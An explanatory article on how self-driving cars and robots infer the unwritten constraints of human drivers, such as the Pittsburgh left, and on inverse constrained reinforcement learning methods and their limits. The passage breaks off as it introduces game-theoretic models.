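# Inferring other agents' constraints in mixed human and AI traffic

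## Written rules and unwritten constraints in shared traffic

Inferring constraints means working out, from how other agents behave, which limits they will not cross. An agent is anything that chooses its own movements, such as a driver, a pilot, a pedestrian, a self-driving car or a warehouse robot. The problem arises wherever machines share space with people, because people coordinate by habit as well as by rule, and a machine that relies only on the rules will sometimes misjudge what a person is about to do. Researchers have studied this mostly on roads, less in the air and least in warehouses. Whether a machine has inferred the right constraint is a separate question from whether it acts safely when it has not.

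### The Pittsburgh left

In Pittsburgh, when a light turns green at a junction without a left-turn arrow, a driver going straight often waits a moment to let an oncoming car turn left first. Locals call this the Pittsburgh left. The custom allows one car per green light, according to Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge*, which reported the same habit in Boston. Pittsburgh Magazine's *When Can You Make a Pittsburgh Left?* tentatively traces it to old streets without left-turn lanes, where one car waiting to turn can hold up everyone behind it. Self-driving cars now have to deal with it too. WPXI's *Waymo’s autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026) reported in September that the company Waymo had vehicles driving themselves in the city, with trained specialists at the wheel, and hoped to launch a commercial service soon.

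State law gives the turning driver no such privilege. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Vehicle turning left*, section 3322 of the state's traffic statutes, requires a driver turning left to yield to any oncoming vehicle "so close as to constitute a hazard". The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Online Driver's Manual* adds that the law only determines who must yield. If that driver fails to, everyone else must still stop or give way to avoid a crash, even if they have a green light, and this matters for machines.

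A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and people follow it because they expect others to. At a junction, drivers could coordinate by letting the turning car go first or by making it wait. Problems arise when two drivers expect different things, which is why Pittwire's *6 laws every Pennsylvania newbie needs to know* (2025) warns newcomers to the University of Pittsburgh about the local custom of letting the turning car go first, though it admits that this is not really a law.

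A norm is a shared expectation about how people should act, and others notice or punish a breach. In Pittsburgh the norm seems to be that a turning driver needs an invitation, typically a wave or a blink of the headlights. Le'Veon Bell, who played for the city's football team, was furious in 2016 when a driver cut across him without an invitation and then waved thanks. "I never gave you the OK," he complained, as quoted in Pittsburgh Magazine.

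A constraint is a limit that an individual agent will not cross, whatever it would gain by doing so, whereas a preference is something the agent trades off against other things. In TribLIVE's *'Pittsburgh Left' seen by many as a local right*, a driver named Mark Moran admitted that the manoeuvre made him angry but defended it for someone stuck at a light and pressed for time. For a driver who thinks this way, yielding to oncoming traffic is a preference, because he would stop doing it if he were in enough of a hurry. It would be a constraint if he yielded however late he was.

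A driver who always gives way and one who usually does look alike on most days. Suppose the first never pulls away in front of a waiting left-turner, and the second does so only if it saves more than ten seconds. At lights where going first saves three seconds, a camera will record both waiting every time. At a light where it saves fifteen, the second driver will go, and a self-driving car whose software has classed him as someone who always waits will turn into his path.

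An unwritten constraint is one that agents follow in practice although no law, manual or signal states it. Aviation also has them. At an airport without a control tower, pilots fly a roughly rectangular circuit around the runway and tell one another by radio where they are. They follow the circuit loosely, sometimes flying it wide, turning in early or extending a leg to stay behind a slower aircraft, so other pilots have to judge which deviations are normal.

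People and robots that meet in a warehouse aisle may keep to one side. Either side would work, so a newcomer cannot deduce which one to use and has to watch what others do. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) asked survey participants about similar choices, including whether a slow vehicle should overtake a pedestrian on the left, overtake on the right or follow. The survey covered pedestrians in crowded places without forklifts or shelving, and there is much less direct evidence from warehouses.

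### Why such constraints stay unwritten

In *Code, Culture, and Concrete*, Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021) sort the rules of the road into four layers, covering what drivers can do (physics), must do (law), should do (official advice) and tend to do (social habit). The layers overlap and sometimes conflict. In an earlier survey that they cite, 88% of 8,971 respondents in 15 countries agreed that "there are unwritten rules". It is harder to agree on what those rules are, partly because they vary from place to place.

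Rule 110 of the Highway Code, Britain's official handbook for road users, allows drivers to flash their headlights only to let others know they are there. Tennant and colleagues observe that British drivers also routinely flash to invite someone to proceed, and that tailgaters flash to make the car in front move over. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists telling these two meanings apart, in whatever driving culture the car is in, among the abilities that self-driving cars need.

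A norm's scope (the places, times and agents it applies to) can be as small as one junction. In 2020 Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pittsburgh's newly redesigned intersection is decidedly anti-Pittsburgh Left* described new signals at 40th Street and Penn Avenue. Traffic going straight along 40th Street gets a green light first, while a flashing yellow arrow reminds drivers turning left to yield. Those drivers get a green arrow afterwards. A car that had learned the Pittsburgh Left elsewhere in the city would make wrong predictions there.

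Drivers' unwritten constraints depend on context as much as on geography. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway. Drivers can safely leave a short gap in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but they need a longer one when traffic is fast and sparse and the weather is bad. No single distance is right for all conditions, so a manual can't usefully specify one. Time of day can matter too. Claims Journal reported that drivers near Ann Arbor, Michigan, regularly crossed a double yellow line during rush hours to queue for a freeway entrance.

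That last habit is also illegal, so a highway authority can hardly publish instructions for it. However, in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) found that 18 specialists in automated vehicles consistently put safety first but were flexible about strict legal compliance, depending on the context. The specialists were responding to a scene in which a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, the opposite lane is empty and the passenger has a meeting to reach. Eighteen interviews cannot settle how cars ought to behave, but they suggest that programming cars only to obey the law would not satisfy the people who design and study them.

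### The debate over a digital highway code

A computer scientist at a self-driving car company asked Tennant and colleagues how to formalise "all the unwritten rules of the road" precisely enough to code. He complained that the law is incomplete and that courts often work out who was at fault only after a crash. "Tell me in advance!" he said. In 2019 John McDermid and others, writing with a company in the field, had called for a digital highway code. This would be a public, machine-readable and complete set of traffic laws, driving codes and conventions. It would specify, for instance, when a car may cross the centre line to pass an obstruction, or what it should do at a broken traffic light.

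Researchers have since begun work on the written rules. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) sets out steps for turning traffic rules into a formal model that software can check for conflicting rules. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a manual review of all 307 rules of the Highway Code, which found that one rule may need several implementations and that some rules repeat others in different words. When two "should" rules conflict, the car may obey either or neither. A car that follows the rules to the letter can also look strange to other people, for example when it drives at night without headlights where the rules permit it.

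*Mind the Gaps* (2025) translates rules on junctions into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can process as logic. Rule 171, which says that drivers must stop behind the line at a Stop sign, is an easy case because the word "must" ties it to a statute. Most of the other rules are harder because they describe how a good driver behaves, in terms that people can interpret but software cannot.

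Even a perfect translation of the Highway Code would include a friendly flash of the headlights only as a breach of Rule 110. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a classification of 21 driving behaviours, lists "courtesy yielding" alongside signals and right of way among the things a car must handle in an unprotected left turn, one without its own green phase. But the car can't work out from this list when to expect courtesy, so it also needs evidence of what drivers at that junction do.

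People also disagree about who should decide what goes into such a code. The computer scientist suggested that if a company's rules turn out to be good, the law should change to match them. Supporters of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's mathematical model of cautious driving, have also hoped that regulators would make its principles binding. Tennant and colleagues object that code tends to erase the distinctions between layers of road rules, make flexible rules rigid and standardise places that differ. They point out that the rules of the last century favoured cars over other road users, often with little public debate, and want the next set debated democratically. Their objection is especially strong for unwritten constraints, because a company that encodes one has in effect chosen which local habits to keep.

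TransportXtra's *Law review for automated vehicles* (2018) reported that Britain's law commissions were asking whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit within tolerances or edge through pedestrians. The government consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft safety principles, to which the Secretary of State for Transport would have to have particular regard when judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The first is that vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, and the fifth is that they should behave in ways that other road users understand. These two could conflict at a junction with a custom like Pittsburgh's. Under the tenth, any data from human drivers that an assessment relies on should come from comparable places and from drivers who "follow traffic rules", which would exclude drivers whose habits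 break the law.

### Rewards, costs and limits

Software can reason about constraints only if they are expressed mathematically, usually as part of a constrained Markov decision process. Liu and colleagues use this framework as the basis for inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the family of methods that infer constraints from recorded behaviour.

The model has four main ingredients. A state describes the situation at one moment: the light is green, the oncoming car is signalling left, both cars are standing still. An action is what the agent can do next, such as wait or pull away. A reward scores what the agent wants, for example progress towards its destination. A cost scores what the constraint is about, say 1 for cutting off a turning car and 0 for anything else. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The agent looks for a policy, a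 rule for choosing actions in each state, that earns as much reward as possible while the cost stays within a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big)\le \epsilon$$

Here π is the policy, and *r* and *c* are the reward and cost of taking action *a* in state *s* at time *t*. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all random outcomes, γ is a number below 1 that gives later events less weight, and ε is the limit. Liu and colleagues also add a term that favours some randomness in the policy, since people do not always pick the best action.

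A constraint is hard if ε equals the lowest cost that any course of action can achieve, usually zero, and soft if ε is higher. Under a hard constraint, the agent never incurs avoidable cost. For example, ignoring γ, a commuter who meets one left-turning car per trip never cuts it off if ε is zero, but may do so on one trip in twenty if ε is 0.05. The cost on that one trip is 1, far above ε, which is allowed because the limit applies to the average.

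A soft constraint closely resembles a preference. Liu and colleagues show that the constrained problem can be rewritten as maximising reward minus λ times cost. As long as circumstances stay the same, an agent with a soft constraint therefore behaves exactly like one whose preferences give the cost a weight of λ. The two behave differently when the stakes change. If arriving early becomes twice as valuable, the agent with a preference keeps the same weight and may cut people off more often, whereas under a constraint the weight rises until the average cost is back within the limit ε. Both descriptions may therefore fit recordings from one kind of traffic yet predict different behaviour in another.

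### Missed and false constraints

One of the two ways inference can go wrong is by missing a real constraint. A self-driving car that does not account for the Pittsburgh left sets off straight ahead as soon as the light turns green, just as the car opposite turns left across its path. According to TribLIVE, a driver going straight may wait, brake hard or hit the turning car. The self-driving car has already set off, so waiting is no longer an option. How often this ends in a collision is unknown, because neither the federal road safety agency nor the state could give TribLIVE figures for left-turn crashes in Pennsylvania, let alone for the Pittsburgh left.

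A false constraint is an inferred constraint that nobody follows. Claims Journal reported in 2017 that Carnegie Mellon University's cars handled the Pittsburgh left by waiting at least a second at a green light for the junction to clear. Where people do make the turn, this pause protects everyone even if the software has inferred nothing about what a particular driver will do. At a junction where nobody makes it, the pause holds up every car behind and may also lead people to cut in. A passenger in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) described people cutting in when robotaxis were slow to follow the car ahead, but blamed late reactions rather than a mistaken belief about local custom.

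A false constraint can make a self-driving car dangerous as well as overly cautious. If the software of a car waiting to turn left from the opposite lane has wrongly concluded that oncoming drivers always let the first car through, the car will turn in front of a driver who does not. Tim Rogers, who owns a driving school near Pittsburgh, warned Pittsburgh Magazine about roads with two oncoming lanes, where a driver in one lane waves the turning car across but the driver in the other has not agreed to yield.

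## How constraints are inferred from one agent's behaviour

One can infer a driver's constraints by comparing what the driver did with what the driver would have done without them. Recorded trajectories, called demonstrations, show what the driver did. A nominal model predicts how the driver would act without the constraint in question. If the model predicts that drivers will often pull away in front of a vehicle waiting to turn left, and no recording shows anyone doing so, a constraint is one possible explanation.

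Scobee and Sastry (2019) quantify this comparison in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Later methods extend the calculation to continuous movement, small samples and people with different goals, though most still require knowing what the driver wants.

### Scoring a constraint

Scobee and Sastry assume that agents usually choose what serves them best, but not always. In their nominal model, the probability of a trajectory ξ grows exponentially with its total reward R(ξ):

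$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

Z is the sum of e^{βR} over every possible trajectory, which makes the probabilities add up to one. β measures how consistently the agent goes for the highest reward. If β is 0, the agent moves at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always taking the best option. With β at 1, one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

A constraint rules some trajectories out. Their probability drops to zero, Z shrinks, and every remaining trajectory becomes more probable. If the excluded trajectories had a combined probability of p under the nominal model, each remaining one becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the whole set of recordings. For N independent demonstrations that all obey the constraint, it rises by a factor of

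$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{N}$$

The best constraint excludes as much of the expected behaviour as possible without excluding anything a demonstrator did. A single recorded violation reduces a constraint's likelihood to zero, which rules it out.

Suppose that when a light turns green, the nominal model gives a driver a 0.4 probability of pulling away in front of a waiting left-turner, and that 20 recordings of this situation contain no such case. Forbidding the manoeuvre raises the likelihood by a factor of (1/0.6)^20, or about 27,000. In other words, drivers who felt free to go would produce 20 recordings like these only about once in 27,000 attempts. Rarer manoeuvres give much weaker evidence:

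| Nominal probability of the manoeuvre | Rise in likelihood after 20 demonstrations without it | Demonstrations needed before its absence has less than a 5% chance of being luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 27,000 times | 6 |
| 0.1 | about 8 times | 29 |
| 0.05 | about 3 times | 59 |

Recordings count towards N only if the driver had the opportunity, so a thousand green lights with nobody waiting to turn left add nothing. The demonstrations also have to be independent, because 20 recordings of one cautious commuter show that commuter's habits rather than how drivers generally behave at the junction. The result depends most on the nominal probability. If the model puts it at 0.4 and the true figure is 0.1, the calculated strength of the evidence will be a factor of 27,000 when it should be a factor of 8.

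Scobee and Sastry describe two ways to get a nominal model. An observer can assume a generic goal, such as reaching the destination quickly, or learn the goal from recordings made before the constraint existed. For a local convention, such recordings may not exist. The observer could instead use recordings from a similar junction without the convention, but drivers there may differ in other ways too.

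Constraints inferred with a generic model can also include limits that have nothing to do with rules. In an example from Scobee and Sastry, a model of cars in general allows accelerations of up to 12 m/s². One car stays below 4 m/s² because of its engine and below 100 km/h because of a speed limit. The method returns both limits as constraints. An observer who learned them from that car would wrongly expect a more powerful car to have the same acceleration limit.

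### Deciding when to stop adding constraints

Used alone, this scoring favours forbidding everything that the demonstrators did not do, since each extra exclusion raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one small constraint at a time, each covering a single state, action or feature of the surroundings. In each round, they pick the constraint that excludes the most remaining probability. This doesn't always find the best combination, but they prove that it excludes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

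The method stops adding constraints when the next one would bring the model's predictions only slightly closer to the recordings. Setting a low threshold for the minimum improvement lets in more false constraints, especially when there are few recordings. With fewer than 10 recordings and a very low threshold, the model matched the recordings closely even though many of its constraints were wrong.

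Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from cell to cell. They used a board of 81 cells and 100 demonstrations from an agent that obeyed known constraints. The method found most of these constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right along the bottom edge, so the agent would hardly ever have made that move even if it were allowed, and its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

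They then used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. For the nominal model, they used recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty. They divided the floor into one-foot squares. The method detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were empty. A lower threshold might have filled in the rest of the obstacle, but at the risk of marking more empty squares.

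### The loop

Scobee and Sastry's method lists possible constraints one by one, which is impossible when positions and speeds vary continuously. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network. Their method, usually shortened to ICRL, gave the field its name, and most of its successors use the same loop:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward under the constraints inferred so far. In the first round there are none.
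2. Run that policy and compare its trajectories with the demonstrations.
3. Where the policy does something profitable that the demonstrators never do, add or tighten a constraint.
4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the demonstrators.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent looking for the shortest path across a grid on which the expert took a detour. In the first round, the agent heads straight for the goal. Since the expert never went that way, the algorithm marks part of the direct path as forbidden. The agent then finds the next shortest path, the algorithm blocks that as well, and this repeats until the expert's path is the only attractive one left.

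Anwar and colleagues' network takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. Each update raises the number for what the demonstrators did and lowers it for what the current policy does. Once the policy and the demonstrators behave alike, the two adjustments cancel out. An extra term pushes all the numbers towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than necessary. Because finding a new policy is slow, the algorithm makes several updates with trajectories from an older policy. It reweights these trajectories to correct for their being out of date, and stops reusing them when the old and new policies differ too much.

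Their simulated robots included a four-legged one called Ant, which earned reward for moving away from its starting point. Going backwards was easier than going forwards, so the researchers forbade it from going more than three units behind the start. ICRL and an imitation-learning method they had adapted for comparison both learned to stay within this limit, and both earned about as much reward as the expert.

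The two methods differed when other robots, including an Ant with two disabled legs, used the learned constraints. With ICRL's constraints, the new robots again did about as well as an expert. With the imitation method's constraints, they never broke the real limit, but they earned less reward than a robot trained with no constraints. The imitation method had learned so many false constraints that the robots could no longer do their job, which counting violations alone would not have revealed.

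Liu and colleagues point out that each update in this loop lowers the score of everything the current policy does, including things the demonstrators also do. On a road, the policy and the demonstrators will both spend most of their time driving normally in the middle of a lane. The conflicting updates slow learning and can make the network label safe behaviour as forbidden. A 2024 method by Peng and Billard, which Liu and colleagues describe, first picks out the most reliably infeasible behaviour and trains the network only on that and the demonstrations.

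Real drivers also break their own rules occasionally. Scobee and Sastry's method requires demonstrations without any violations, and they warn that it may otherwise learn a weaker set of constraints. If 99 drivers wait for the left-turning car and one goes, the method has to reject the constraint. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* instead infers soft constraints, which allow occasional violations, and includes tests in highway driving scenarios. This makes it possible to learn that drivers at a junction nearly always wait, though how often they don't still matters to a car about to turn.

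### Distributions instead of single answers

The probability that a constraint is real depends on its likelihood factor, which measures how much the evidence favours it, and on how plausible it was beforehand. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidates as equally plausible. If only one in a thousand candidates is real, a factor of 27,000 makes a constraint about 96% probable, whereas a factor of 8 leaves it below 1%. A modest factor is therefore not enough to accept a constraint when there are thousands of candidates to check.

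Bayesian methods include this reasoning and return a probability distribution over constraints. In *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar infer this distribution from partial trajectories and even from disconnected moments, which suits footage from roadside cameras that record a car for only a few seconds. Their method can also use demonstrations from imperfect drivers.

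These methods sample combinations of constraints because there are too many to check them all. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) describes a version that learns from a person's rankings of demonstrations. At each step, the algorithm picks a feature at random and changes either whether it counts as a constraint or the size of its penalty. It then recalculates how well the result explains the rankings and decides whether to accept the change. Over many steps, well-supported constraints appear more often in the samples.

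Sampling becomes slow in large spaces. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) adds a version that infers constraints in parts of the space and then joins them. For continuous spaces, Liu and colleagues describe a variational method, in which a neural network learns to approximate the distribution directly.

A distribution is useful only if the software acts on the uncertainty in it. Many methods reduce the distribution to an average, which doesn't show whether it is based on ten recordings or a thousand. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the user choose a confidence level. Its algorithm then looks for a constraint that is, with that level of confidence, at least as strict as the true one.

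In the paper's example, φ is the fraction of people who would judge a particular lane change safe. φ is unknown, so the algorithm represents the uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on the amount of evidence for and against the lane change being safe. At 90% confidence, the algorithm uses the value that φ has a 90% chance of exceeding.

For instance, if nine comparable demonstrations count in favour of the lane change and none against, the average of the distribution is 0.91 but the 90% value is only 0.79. With 99 demonstrations in favour, the figures are 0.99 and 0.98. The algorithm is therefore stricter when it has less evidence. If the resulting policy is too cautious to be useful, the user can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence level.

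Subramanian and colleagues compared their method with four others on five simulated robots and two highway tasks. At a confidence level of 70%, their method should violate the true constraint less than 30% of the time. Theirs met this limit on every robot except a pendulum, where the other methods did even worse. On a simulated walking robot at 80% confidence, the violation rate was below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and rewards rose with the number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% made violations rarer but also lowered rewards. They found that 70–80% gave the best balance.

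A 70% or 80% guarantee is weak for safety. It also covers only the uncertainty from having few demonstrations, not errors from a wrong nominal model, which more recordings of the same kind will not correct.

In traffic, an overly strict estimate of a constraint makes a car cautious if the car adopts the constraint as its own, for example as a minimum gap to the car ahead, but is dangerous if the car uses it to predict whether an oncoming driver will yield. For prediction, the software would need the opposite guarantee, that the inferred constraint is no stricter than the real one.

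### Rewards that imitate constraints

A preference and a constraint can produce the same recorded behaviour until the rewards change. In an example based on one by Liu and colleagues, a short route goes through a certain place and earns a reward of 10, and a long route avoids it and earns 9. An expert always takes the long route. An observer could explain every recording by concluding either that the place is forbidden or that entering it carries a penalty of 2, which would reduce the value of the short route to 8.

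Now suppose the value of the long route falls to 7. If the place is forbidden, the expert will still take the long route. If there is only a penalty for entering it, the expert will switch to the short route, which is still worth 8. Watching the expert for longer under the old conditions would not have distinguished the two explanations, because both predicted the same choice every time. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the observations fit only one constraint or several equally well.

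According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), ICRL methods generally get around the problem by assuming that the reward is known and then looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. A robot's designer may know the reward, but someone watching traffic can't see whether a driver is late for work. Software that assumes all drivers want to arrive as early as possible may mistake a relaxed driver for one who obeys many constraints.

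Another approach is to learn a single reward that includes the penalties, instead of learning the reward and constraints separately. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explores whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what an agent is trying to achieve, can infer constraints this way. Liu and colleagues note that this makes training more stable but that the result generalises less well to new situations. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise argues that although a reward can include penalties for unsafe behaviour, methods need to treat safety explicitly if what they learn is to transfer efficiently to new tasks. The simpler approach may well be good enough in a setting that doesn't change, but a car's setting changes when it meets a driver in a hurry.

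If people with very different goals all avoid the same thing, a shared constraint becomes a better explanation than a shared preference. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) applies this idea to simulated driving, where the demonstrators take different routes or have different driving styles. Its method, CoCoRL, does not require their rewards as input. The constraints it learned led to safe driving and transferred to other tasks and environments, where methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often did poorly.

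### Separating shared constraints from individual preferences

In May 2026, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues went further and tried to recover preferences and constraints together in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. Their method, MOCI, takes a mixed set of trajectories with no labels showing who produced each one. It assumes that people fall into a certain number of types, each with its own preferences, and that the same constraints apply to everyone.

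MOCI starts with an initial estimate of each type's preferences and calculates how likely each trajectory is to have come from each type. It then adjusts each type's preferences to fit the trajectories that probably belong to it. From the places that nobody visited, it forbids the one whose removal best explains all the trajectories together, and it keeps forbidding places this way until the improvement becomes too small. The whole process then repeats with the new preferences and constraints.

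Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids with grass, rocks and water. One simulated expert preferred grass and the other rocks, and neither could enter the water. Each produced ten trajectories, which the researchers shuffled together. On a grid of 25 cells, MOCI's mean squared error in recovering the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method derived from Scobee and Sastry's and 0.36 for ICRL. If each cell is classed as either forbidden or allowed, MOCI got about one cell in 37 wrong, the maximum-likelihood method one in four, and ICRL one in three.

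Separating the two types of expert explains little of this improvement. When Shah and colleagues reran MOCI assuming only one type, the average error over 50 runs was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two types, and individual runs varied by more than that difference. MOCI found 93.5% of the forbidden cells with one type and 95.5% with two. Most of its lead must therefore come from something else in the procedure. It may come from learning a reward from the trajectories, whereas the maximum-likelihood method uses a fixed one.

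The experiment also doesn't test whether MOCI can handle the hardest case, distinguishing a dislike that everyone shares from a real prohibition, because both experts disliked water as well as being unable to enter it. On the road, nearly everyone dislikes braking hard, and an observer could easily mistake that for a rule. MOCI must also be given the number of types in advance, which isn't known for drivers. It can infer only hard constraints, but drivers break most of their rules from time to time.

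### Places where nobody went

MOCI correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several dry cells that neither expert had visited, because they had no reason to go there. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that sparse recordings can lead the algorithm to "hallucinate constraints" in such places. With the number of trajectories fixed at 20, the rate of false constraints rose slightly as the grid grew from 25 to 100 cells, because the experts covered less of it.

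The usual remedy is to prefer small constraints that still explain the behaviour. Liu and colleagues show a path that bends around the middle of a grid. A barrier across the middle explains the bend. Barriers along the top and bottom edges would fit the path equally well but don't help explain it. A method that penalises the size of the constraint keeps only the middle barrier.

This produces fewer false constraints but misses some real ones. A limit that nobody has a reason to test, such as Scobee and Sastry's diagonal move, is hardly detectable in the data. A driver who never mounts the pavement on a clear road gives almost no evidence of what he would do if a lorry blocked it. The nominal model assigns pavement driving a very low probability when the road is clear, so even thousands of recordings from clear roads would barely raise the likelihood of a constraint. Twenty recordings of drivers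 stuck behind a lorry would provide far more evidence.

Shah and colleagues explain that a high threshold makes MOCI overlook real walls, while a low one makes it treat ground that the experts merely disliked as a wall. No setting avoids both errors when the recordings lack the necessary evidence. An observer can look for situations in which obeying the supposed constraint would leave the driver worse off, but usually can't create them on a public road.

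### Learning without unsafe examples

A network needs examples of both safe and unsafe behaviour to learn to distinguish them, but careful drivers provide only safe ones. ICRL generates the unsafe examples by exploring with its own policy, which may break the constraint many times before the method learns it. This is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable around pedestrians. Some methods avoid it by learning from a fixed set of recordings, but they add trajectories from worse policies that may have broken the constraint, and someone has to collect those too.

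*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presents a method that creates the unsafe examples artificially. The method first learns from the expert's demonstrations how the vehicle or robot responds to its controls. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the control inputs slightly at random and predicts where they would have led. If the altered version would have earned more reward than the expert's, the method treats it as unsafe, because the expert would presumably have chosen it if it were safe.

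A short-term gain can reduce later reward, so the method adds an estimate of the reward after the stretch ends. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert's behaviour is optimal within the constraints and the predictions are exact, any altered version of that behaviour that scores higher must break a constraint somewhere.

The CF-KKT method also draws on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test in optimisation theory for whether a solution is the best its constraints allow. Roughly, if an expert could gain by moving a little further in some direction but doesn't, a constraint must be preventing the move. For example, a driver who accelerates to exactly 50 km/h and then holds that speed on an empty road reveals the limit without exceeding it.

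Zhang and colleagues tested CF-KKT in four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles. They measured the overlap between the inferred and real obstacles on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). CF-KKT averaged 0.707. The main competing method, ICSDICE, averaged 0.425, even though it was also given recordings that might contain violations.

They then used the inferred obstacles to plan new routes. In a zigzag maze, the vehicle was inside a real obstacle 9.3% of the time with CF-KKT's map and 20.9% of the time with ICSDICE's. Even with a perfect map, it was inside one 6% of the time, because the controller that steered along the route sometimes cut corners. A better method for learning constraints would therefore not have prevented all of the violations.

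On five simulated robots with more complicated bodies, CF-KKT reduced violations by between 34.6% and 96.8% compared with ICSDICE. The largest reduction was on a version of Ant, where the average number of violating steps in a 1,000-step run fell from 87.5 to 2.8. The safer behaviour sometimes performed worse, and on this robot it earned about a tenth less reward. CF-KKT learned its constraints from 50,000 recorded steps of expert behaviour, while the competing methods also had 200,000 steps from worse policies.

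CF-KKT, the method from Zhang and colleagues, removes the need for unsafe data, but its weakness is that it assumes the expert is close to perfect. People sometimes miss gaps in traffic because they are tired, distracted or in no hurry, and the method doesn't make these reasons any easier to observe. It would infer a false constraint from a missed gap because going would have earned more reward. The main experiments also assume a known reward, so a penalty can still be mistaken for a constraint.

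### From gridworlds to traffic

The grids in these tests have between 25 and 100 cells. Even a crude description of two cars approaching a junction needs four numbers, a position and a speed for each car. With ten possible values per number, there are 10,000 possible situations. A third car raises that to a million, without counting traffic lights, indicators, pedestrians or the weather. Twenty trajectories can cover much of a 25-cell grid but almost none of the possible situations at a junction.

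Neural networks can handle many more variables. Anwar and colleagues' Ant needs 113 numbers to describe its body and movement, but the constraint to be learned was a single fixed straight line on the floor. Drivers' constraints shift with conditions, so a realistic test would need a complicated constraint as well as a complicated body.

The highway tasks come closest to real traffic. Subramanian and colleagues used recordings of human drivers from HighD, a dataset filmed by drone above German motorways, and their method again did better than the others. But the researchers set the constraints themselves, one on speed and one on the distance between vehicles. This made it possible to score the answers, but it means the tests show only that a method can recover a known numerical limit, not that it can discover an unwritten custom.

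Another difference is that the water in Shah and colleagues' grid and the obstacles in Zhang and colleagues' mazes stay the same whatever the agent does, while drivers react to each other. More data or larger networks would not remove this difference. For example, an oncoming driver may wait only because the car turning left has already begun to creep forward. The recording then shows the result of both drivers' decisions, and a method that attributes it entirely to the oncoming driver's constraint may wrongly predict that he will wait for a car that stays still.

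## Inferring constraints when agents react to one another

When a driver brakes near a self-driving car, the car's software has to infer whether the driver is following a norm or reacting to the car. Scobee and Sastry's scoring method can't distinguish these if its nominal model leaves out the self-driving car's movements. Suppose recordings show 20 oncoming drivers waiting for the self-driving car to turn left. Under a nominal model based on drivers facing a stationary car, these recordings would be strong evidence of a constraint. But if the self-driving car was creeping forward each time, few drivers would have pulled away even without a constraint, so the recordings are only weak evidence.

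Adding the turning car's movements to the nominal model solves part of the problem. However, the car may have crept forward because its software predicted that the driver would stop, while the driver stopped because he expected the car to keep coming. In that case, each decision depended on a prediction of the other, so the model has to cover both. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, can model them together.

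### Generalised Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. In traffic, one agent's choice limits what the others can do, since two cars can't occupy the same space. An equilibrium under constraints like this is called a generalised Nash equilibrium. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) defines it as a feasible set of policies in which no player has "a feasible unilateral deviation that can reduce their cost". In its two-car example, each car's cost depends on reaching its goal, and the cars share a constraint against colliding.

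Suppose drivers A and B arrive at opposite ends of a gap between parked cars that is wide enough for only one car, and each wants to lose as little time as possible. If A goes and B waits, that is an equilibrium, because B can't enter and A has no reason to wait. The same is true if B goes and A waits. If both wait, that is not an equilibrium, because either could save time by going.

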